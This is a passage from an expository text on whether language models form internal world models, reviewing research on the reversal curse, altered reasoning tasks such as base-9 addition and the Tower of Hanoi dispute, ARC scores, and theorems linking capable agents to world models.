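Celebrities' names appear much more often than their parents' names, so the difference could come from the training data. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented people and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could often give the description when asked who Daphne Barrington was, but they almost never gave her name when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse.

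The failure is strong evidence against a globally coherent model of the world, in which the two sentences would express one fact. Training seems instead to have stored something closer to an entry that the model can retrieve only from the first name. This fits earlier research, cited by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that the early and middle layers supply information about a person or place at the last token of its name. If the film's name comes first, the information supplied there does not lead back to the director.

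Models can usually answer both questions when the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, so the failure doesn't show that they can't represent a relation in both directions. Their activations then contain a record of the text, which they can search from either end. The failure occurs with facts stored in the weights during training, and it depends partly on how the training text is arranged. Olga Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that it largely disappeared when they also trained models on text in reverse order, with the names left intact.

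A model can therefore use "Texas" to infer Austin from Dallas and still fail to name a film's director. The experiments on intermediate steps examined how models answered questions they were able to answer, while the reversal experiments tested which questions a model could answer after learning a fact. Together they suggest that language models can use general concepts in an inference, but only when they can retrieve the facts it requires.

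## What do failures on altered problems show?

The reversal curse appears when researchers keep a fact the same and reverse the question. In similar tests on arithmetic, logic and puzzles, researchers take a problem that a model can solve, change something that should not matter, and check whether the model still solves it. For example, a model that can work out the cost of three apples but not the cost of three pears must be relying on something about apples.

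### The inference and its exceptions

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input, such as the numbers 27 and 35, and w is the set of conditions people take for granted, such as counting in base ten. An ordinary test uses new inputs under the usual conditions, but an altered problem can also change the conditions while the general procedure stays the same. A system that uses the general procedure should then do about as well as before, while one that relies on stored answers, or on heuristics that hold only under the usual conditions, should do worse.

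Like any inference from performance to competence, this one can go wrong in both directions:

| | Solves the altered problem | Fails the altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the general procedure | Expected | Possible if the answer is too long, the wording is ambiguous or the format is unusual |
| Doesn't use it | Possible if the training data contained this problem or similar ones | Expected |

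A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. When the network trained on shortest taxi routes failed after detours, the researchers knew every route in its training data. Hardly anyone knows this much about a commercial language model. Success on an altered problem is therefore strong evidence of a general procedure only if the model is unlikely to have seen similar problems. A failure strongly suggests that the model lacks such a procedure only if a system that had one would rarely fail.

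### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. Addition works as it does in base 10, except that one carries on reaching nine. In 27 + 35, 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62.

Wu and colleagues gave this and ten other altered tasks to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. To check that a model had understood the new conditions, they also asked it something much easier, such as which number follows 28 in base 9. (It is 30.) These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

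| Task | Altered condition | Usual | Altered | Easy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Place objects by compass directions | Map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
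| Draw logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually answered questions about the new conditions correctly but did worse on the tasks under them. Half of the chess openings were legal, so its 53.6% accuracy in judging legality under the altered rules was hardly better than guessing.

Familiarity explains part of this. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. But even 38.6% accuracy requires some method beyond recitation, because a random guess at a two-digit sum is almost never right. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%, and so few examples could hardly teach addition to a system that knew nothing about it. GPT-4 probably had much of the general procedure but did not reliably apply it without help.

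The altered tasks may also be slightly harder in themselves. Sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average than in base 10. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse at first but succeed with enough time. The scores come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, before developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, so they don't show what current models can do.

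### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. In further versions, they added steps or inserted a clause that did not affect the answer.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
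|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on versions with new names and numbers, which may indicate contamination. The difference was small for the strongest models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it is not statistically significant under a test other researchers consider more suitable.

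They were struck by how much a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But suppose a model answered every question correctly with a fixed probability of 79%. Its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

and Gemma2-9b's was 3.0. The variation shows that the model got some versions of a question right and others wrong. Random slips would explain this as well as sensitivity to particular numbers would.

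Adding relevant clauses makes a problem longer and harder, so a lower score on those problems doesn't show that a model was matching patterns. Irrelevant clauses are a better test because they leave the solution unchanged. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. They seem to have used a heuristic that turns "smaller" into subtraction.

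Some of these problems can be read in more than one way. School problems seldom contain irrelevant information, so a reader may assume that every clause matters. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items, which gives an understandable answer but not the intended one. Another problem was to find the current cost of some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291, a mistake that is harder to excuse. It did better than the other models on such problems, but its score was still almost 19 points lower than on the original questions.

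### Recombining known words

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn's term for the ability to rearrange familiar parts. They used a small artificial language in which "walk twice" stands for the actions WALK WALK. LSTMs and similar networks learned this language almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on data in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The best network carried out about 1% of longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", although it had learned "walk twice".

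According to Millière and Buckner, transformers trained on artificial languages were nearly perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure, but failed almost completely when they had to build deeper structures than those in the training data. The tests were partly responsible for the failures, because the networks had learned accidental features of the notation, such as a link between a structure and its position. They improved considerably after researchers rewrote the training data without changing its meaning.

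Large language models can also handle Lake and Baroni's commands with the right prompt. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a model 14 worked examples that broke long commands into parts, and it carried out at least 99% of new ones. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it carried out 16%. The test had been public for four years, so contamination may have helped, but it can't explain the difference between the two prompts.

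In 2023, Lake and Baroni proposed a new training method, in which a transformer is trained on a long series of small, randomly generated languages. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them was useless and the network had to infer the rules from a few examples. On new languages, it was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

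Critics found that this network failed on trivial variations of what it had learned. Its answers depended on which label stood for which meaning, and it could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. Millière and Buckner note that people aren't perfectly systematic either, so part of the disagreement is about whether to compare the network with people or with an ideal symbol system. But the limit on repetitions counts against the network by either standard, because a person who has grasped "three times" can usually also do something nine times.

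### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to avoid contamination. They pointed out that people had done better on a 2025 mathematics exam than on the 2024 one while models did worse, possibly because the models had seen the older questions. They therefore used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

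| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Get n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
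| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple general rule. To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

All the reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy collapsed at around eight discs. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although most were far from their length limits. Non-reasoning models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed at smaller sizes.

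Two results seemed to be evidence that the models weren't using a general procedure. First, including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, although the models then only had to carry it out. Second, in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, although the same rule covers both. It also made more than 100 correct moves in that puzzle but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web.

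Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the final answer for n discs takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Thirteen discs would need about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000, so no model could have written out that solution. But eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen argues that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes an example from one model's output. However, an answer cut short would break off, whereas the models in Apple's study made wrong moves. With eight discs, the first error came at around move 40 of 255.

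Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-person boat used in the experiment. The study had counted these cases as failures. The revised version leaves them out, along with towers of more than 12 discs. The main result for River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs.

Finally, Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the general rule, but the program is a standard coding exercise, so they could have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use software for a similar reason. The algorithms are probably in the training data, and running one would not show whether a model can follow the steps itself.

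### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so output length can't be the whole cause. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved discs back and forth endlessly.

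They also repeated River Crossing with only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple cycle in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent, so the model only has to count pairs. With a boat for three, it has to search for a safe order. A puzzle with a longer solution is therefore not always harder.

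The Tower of Hanoi is a different case, since each move follows from a simple rule but depends on where all the discs are. Small errors may be enough to explain the collapse. If slips were independent and a model got 99% of moves right, it would solve five discs 73% of the time and eight discs only 8% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits badly for long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The accuracy a then depends on the length of the task c by

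a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. If q is 2, this simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With a made-up noise rate of 0.001, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 40 | 46% |
| 80 | 14% |

The method stays the same throughout, even though the scores appear to collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the two-parameter formula by giving three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. It fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. Where the formula fits well, it can explain the scores without assuming that reasoning breaks down at some problem size. But a good fit can't show which method produced the answers, and Raju and Netrapalli also found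 some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

If accumulated slips are the problem, correcting them along the way should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, separate copies of a language model voted until one answer had a sufficient lead, and the system discarded suspicious answers. Without correction, a model would need to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of success. The models made single moves reliably enough for voting to remove the errors, but the researchers' program divided up the task for them.

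Slips don't explain why a model continues after an error without correcting it. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B attempted the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. After 22 correct moves, it put a large disc on a smaller one. It then made 40 more moves and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, the correct number for six discs. A person with real discs would see the mistake. A model that writes only a list of moves has to track the position in its activations, and this one evidently failed to do so. Researchers could check this by probing its activations for the position just before the first illegal move, as they did for grammatical number. Feedback helps small models on a different kind of task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that a later 4-billion-weight Qwen model became more accurate on long calculations when it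 could run its programs and revise them repeatedly.

The dispute is therefore weak evidence that these models had no general rule for the Tower of Hanoi. It better supports the narrower claim that models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known rule over hundreds of steps on their own.

### Tests that resist memorisation

François Chollet designed the ARC tests to make stored answers useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles secret. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

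Scores have risen quickly:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The recent scores are strong evidence that current models generalise to new puzzles of these kinds. The models could not have looked up stored answers, because the puzzles were secret, and no single fixed heuristic works when the rules keep changing. The scores also refute the prediction that language models would never pass such tests.

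High scores on a test are weaker evidence of generalisation to new kinds of problem once the test is public, because developers can produce thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. A test is therefore most informative when it first appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% on the original ARC test, but the ARC Prize Foundation measured it at 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that require exploration, which the original grid puzzles don't, so this is not a small alteration. Still, skill at the grid puzzles carried over very little.

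The score also depends on the program that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can see of its earlier moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard program, which treats all models alike, and 99.9% with a program that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score partly reflected how well it could keep track of a long game.

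Neither score shows how the model finds a rule. It could form a hypothesis from the examples and test it, or combine many fragments of rules from similar puzzles and keep whichever combination fits. Both methods could solve a puzzle that nobody has seen before. They might give different results on some further alteration, just as KataGo's method failed when an opponent built rings, but researchers would have to know which alteration to try.

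### Whether the written steps matter

The steps that a reasoning model writes may not show how it reaches its answer. Kambhampati and his colleagues tested this with small transformers that they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. A* has exact rules, so a program could check every step that a model wrote. Models trained on correct steps sometimes found a correct path after writing invalid steps. The researchers then trained models on examples whose steps came from a different maze. These models did about as well, and they did better on some unfamiliar types of maze.

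One possible explanation is that extra tokens let a transformer do more computation, whatever the tokens are. Jacob Pfau and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers could learn to use meaningless dots to solve certain problems that they couldn't solve without them. If this explanation is right, a model could have a sound method even if the steps it writes are invalid.

The maze results may not apply to large language models. The maze networks learned a single task from scratch, while language models learn from explanations that people wrote because the steps lead to the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short or altered the steps that language models wrote. The answers changed a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Anthropic's later tracing experiments also found arithmetic cases in which the answer depended on the written steps and others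 in which it did not. Whether the steps matter therefore depends on the model and the task, and researchers can test this by changing the steps.

### People also fail altered problems

In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D, it has a 3 on the other side". The right answer is D and 7, but typically only about one person in ten gives it. Most people succeed at a version with the same logic, where the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over a certain age.

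Psychologists call this a content effect. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and language models on this task and two others. Both reasoned better when the content fitted common sense. They were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was true, as in "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". GPT-4's lower score on premises that contradict common sense is a similar effect.

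Nearly everyone shows content effects, so they don't prove that a system has no grasp of logic. They are better evidence that logical ability and familiar content interact, which is also how Wu and colleagues interpret their results. But the comparison with people doesn't excuse errors that few adults would make, such as taking 10% off today's prices because last year's were lower. Shared errors also don't show that people and models reason in the same way, because language models learn from text that contains people's beliefs and many of their mistakes.

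## Why would training produce an internal model, and when does it not?

A network that solves a familiar problem but fails an altered version may have reduced its loss without learning the general rule. Training reinforces any method that reduces the loss, so whether a network learns a model of its task depends partly on the resources that the alternatives would require.

### The economy argument

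In the five-cell corridor, a table of all legal strings of 100 moves would need more than 10⁴³ entries. A counter needs only five states and 13 transitions, one for each legal move in each cell. A network with a few million weights is too small to store the table but can easily store the counter.

The amount of data matters too. A network trained repeatedly on ten strings could memorise them and reach a lower training loss than a counter, which can't predict the random moves exactly. To memorise 100,000 strings, the network would have to store ten million moves, while a counter would stay the same size. A penalty on large weights can further favour the general method, as it did in the modular-addition network.

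But a few heuristics can be simpler than a counter. In a long string, a perfect counter leaves as much uncertainty about the next move as a choice among 2.65 equally likely moves. For a network that ignores the history and always predicts the average frequencies of L, R and "stay", the uncertainty equals a choice among 2.98. A counter can improve on that network only by this difference, and a heuristic that recognises many of the visits to cells 1 and 5 achieves part of the improvement. If every training string were only five moves long, the rule "no R after four Rs" would always be right about whether R is legal, so replacing it would not reduce the loss.

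The economy argument is that a network will probably learn an internal model when the data are too varied for a lookup table or a few heuristics, because the model is more compact. This doesn't prove that training will find the model, since training adjusts weights in small steps and may never reach the most compact solution.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

People sometimes cite a theorem from 1970 as proof that any successful system must contain a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, such as a thermostat, that gives a response r when a system is in state s. Together, r and s determine an outcome z. They called regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

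H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as low as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. By this measure, a heating system that kept a room at exactly 5 degrees would be perfect.

Conant and Ashby proved that, among regulators that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, the simplest always gives the same response in the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response in a state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, dropping one of them makes the regulator simpler without changing the entropy.

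Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this function could give the same response in every state. In the corridor, an agent that always stays put never makes an illegal move. If the outcome is whether its move is legal, the outcome's entropy is zero, so the agent counts as a model of the corridor even though it has no record of which cell it is in.

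Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and called them unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

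In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator. However, the model can be trivial, and a regulator has one only in the sense that an observer can choose to interpret it that way. The theorem therefore can't establish what is inside a network.

### What a capable agent must contain

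Richens and colleagues proved a more informative theorem about agents that pursue goals. They define an agent as a rule that chooses an action based on a history and a goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can fully observe the current state and get from any state to any other.

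Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P and the estimate is P̂, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose the corridor is slippery and R moves the agent from cell 3 to cell 4 only 70% of the time. If the agent achieves the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the estimate of this probability is off by at most 0.065. If it achieves only half that rate, the error is at most 0.092. An accurate model can therefore be recovered even from an agent that fails often, if its goals are deep enough.

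In the proof, the agent has to try R in cell 3 a hundred times, returning to the cell after each attempt. It also has to predict whether R will work at most r times or more than r times, and it succeeds overall if the prediction is right. A capable agent picks "more than r" when r is 20 and "at most r" when r is 90. Its choice switches when r is around 70, which reveals the 70% probability that R works. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

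The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals end with their next action. To get from cell 3 to cell 4, such an agent only needs to choose R, which is the best move whether it works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent like this can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action. The theorem also doesn't cover networks trained only to predict, such as Othello-GPT, because they receive no goals.

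Real agents often manage some long tasks and fail others completely, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that all failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from the agents' choices still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe and to agents that handle a narrower range of goals.

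Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model. They count an agent as containing a model if someone else could work out the model from the agent's choices, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The reason to doubt that a real network works this way is that the table would be too large to fit in it, so the theorem supports a conclusion about a network's internal workings only when combined with the economy argument.

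### What optimal prediction requires

A network that predicts what comes next can treat histories that end in the same state alike without losing accuracy, because any given continuation has the same probability after each of them.

Sometimes the data don't reveal the state. Suppose an observer sees the agent's random moves but doesn't know where it started, and considers all five cells equally likely. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each cell, which researchers call a belief state. Each L that the observer sees changes these probabilities:

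| Moves seen | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| L | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 0 |
| L, L | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| L, L, L | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, L, L, L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one L, the agent is most likely in cell 4, because it can only have got there from cell 5, where it chooses L half the time. In cells 2, 3 and 4, it chooses L only a third of the time.

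Each row of the table is a point in a space of probabilities. For a process with three hidden states, the points lie in a triangle, and in some processes they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of such a process, without giving them the hidden states or the fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states, and the result closely resembled the predicted fractal. The fit shows that the activations contain the belief states, but it doesn't by itself show that the network uses them.

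*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines whether networks that predict only the next token keep more information than that prediction requires. A walker starts in the middle of a grid and moves left, right, up or down at random, but it must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 moves. In one version, the endpoint is the starting point. A walker that is back there after two moves and one that is back after four both have a 25% chance of making each move next, but their futures differ because the first has 18 moves left and the second has 16. In another version, obstacles leave only "up" and "down" available at three different positions, so the next move is equally predictable from all three.

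The researchers trained small transformers on the first few moves of such walks. The transformers predicted as well as anyone could, and they kept the three positions apart. After the attention step, three numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in their activations:

x/t, y/t and log t

where x and y are the walker's coordinates and t is the number of moves so far. Attention computes the first two by averaging. Each move adds a vector in its own direction, and opposite moves have opposite vectors, so the average after R, R, U represents (2/3, 1/3). Later layers turn the position and time into probabilities for the next move. Well-trained networks for different versions of the task had almost the same activations after attention, and diverged only in the later layers.

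The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, including LSTMs. These predicted just as well, and probes could recover the walker's position and the time from their memory. But the position and time accounted for only part of the memory's contents, and no separate stage contained mainly those numbers. A recurrent network has to keep the three positions distinct because it can't reread earlier moves when the difference matters. Optimal prediction therefore required both kinds of network to track the position, but it didn't determine how they organised that information.

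The experiment covers only short walks in a tiny world and didn't test the networks on unfamiliar kinds of walk. It therefore doesn't show whether a separate stage for the position makes a network better at anything.

### Do large models converge on the same representation?

If an accurate model of the world is the best way to predict many kinds of data, good networks should become more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks are converging in this way, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that models approach a common representation of it as they grow and improve.

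Researchers can test this by giving an image model photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph and caption pair, they list the other pairs with the most similar activations in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If a photograph of a dog is closest to photographs of wolves and foxes, its caption should be closest to the captions about wolves and foxes. Huh and colleagues reported that this agreement increases as models become more capable.

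Gröger and colleagues challenged the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best similarity score. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, so the best score will be fairly high by chance, and larger models usually have more layers. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for randomly matched items. This largely removed the trend towards similarity in the overall arrangement of items. The representations of larger models were still more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

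Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can itself make the trend disappear, so it remains open whether the overall arrangements converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging to.

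*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations in different models. The models could instead share a statistical summary of their training data, including its accidental correlations. For example, if many networks learned to detect pneumonia from the same hospitals' X-rays, they might all rely on the hospitals' marks on the images. Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence that they learned the same patterns than that those patterns reflect the underlying reality.

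### Correct outputs from disordered internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that better performance implies better representations. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so researchers can display any unit's output as an image.

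One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The site then randomly changed the networks behind those pictures. The skull's ancestors had become symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, until it produced a virtually identical skull.

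Inside the Picbreeder network, most units computed symmetrical patterns, and some corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing one weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the other network, the units computed irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one regularity separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

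These two networks prove that identical outputs don't require similar internals, but they don't show that disorder is common in larger networks. The experiment also did little to favor learning the symmetry, because every pixel was in the training data and there were no unseen cases in which it would have helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent the symmetry.

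Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but it gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned a general method of adding or might simply have better coverage of separate cases, and behaviour alone can't settle which. Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against complete fracture, because the model used the same addition features in sums and in journal citations. But Kumar and colleagues regard the method that uses these features as a collection of heuristics, so a model can reuse a component widely without having a single general procedure.

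Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on the same kind of picture and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units computed more symmetrical patterns. They then changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Some changes to their networks passed this test, but none did in networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods. Networks with more or fewer layers than the best one for a picture also scored lower.

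Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed the loss. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and rewarded the first when the rebuilt activations were accurate. This encouraged regular patterns, which are easier to compress, and the units of the picture networks became visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with this reward and a penalty on large weights learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with the penalty alone. This is some evidence that regular representations help a network generalise, but only on a small task with an exact rule.

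### Which conditions favour a model

Researchers have some evidence for four conditions that make a model more likely than a set of heuristics:

| Condition | Shown so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Varied data | Taxi and Othello networks trained on random moves were more coherent than those trained on purposeful ones | That variety was the cause, and that it has the same effect in large language models |
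| Long-horizon goals | A sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal a model of its environment | That training on such goals produces agents this capable, and that they plan with the model |
| Input format | Orbit networks predicted better with coordinates than with tokens, and the number of past positions affected whether probes read forces or ellipses more accurately | That a better format would lead large models to general physical laws |
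| Architecture | Transformers isolated the grid walker's position, and recurrent networks did not | That isolating the state makes a network more reliable on new tasks |

The evidence on varied data is hard to interpret because the more varied training sets in the Othello and video experiments were also larger. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of examples fixed and change only how varied they are.

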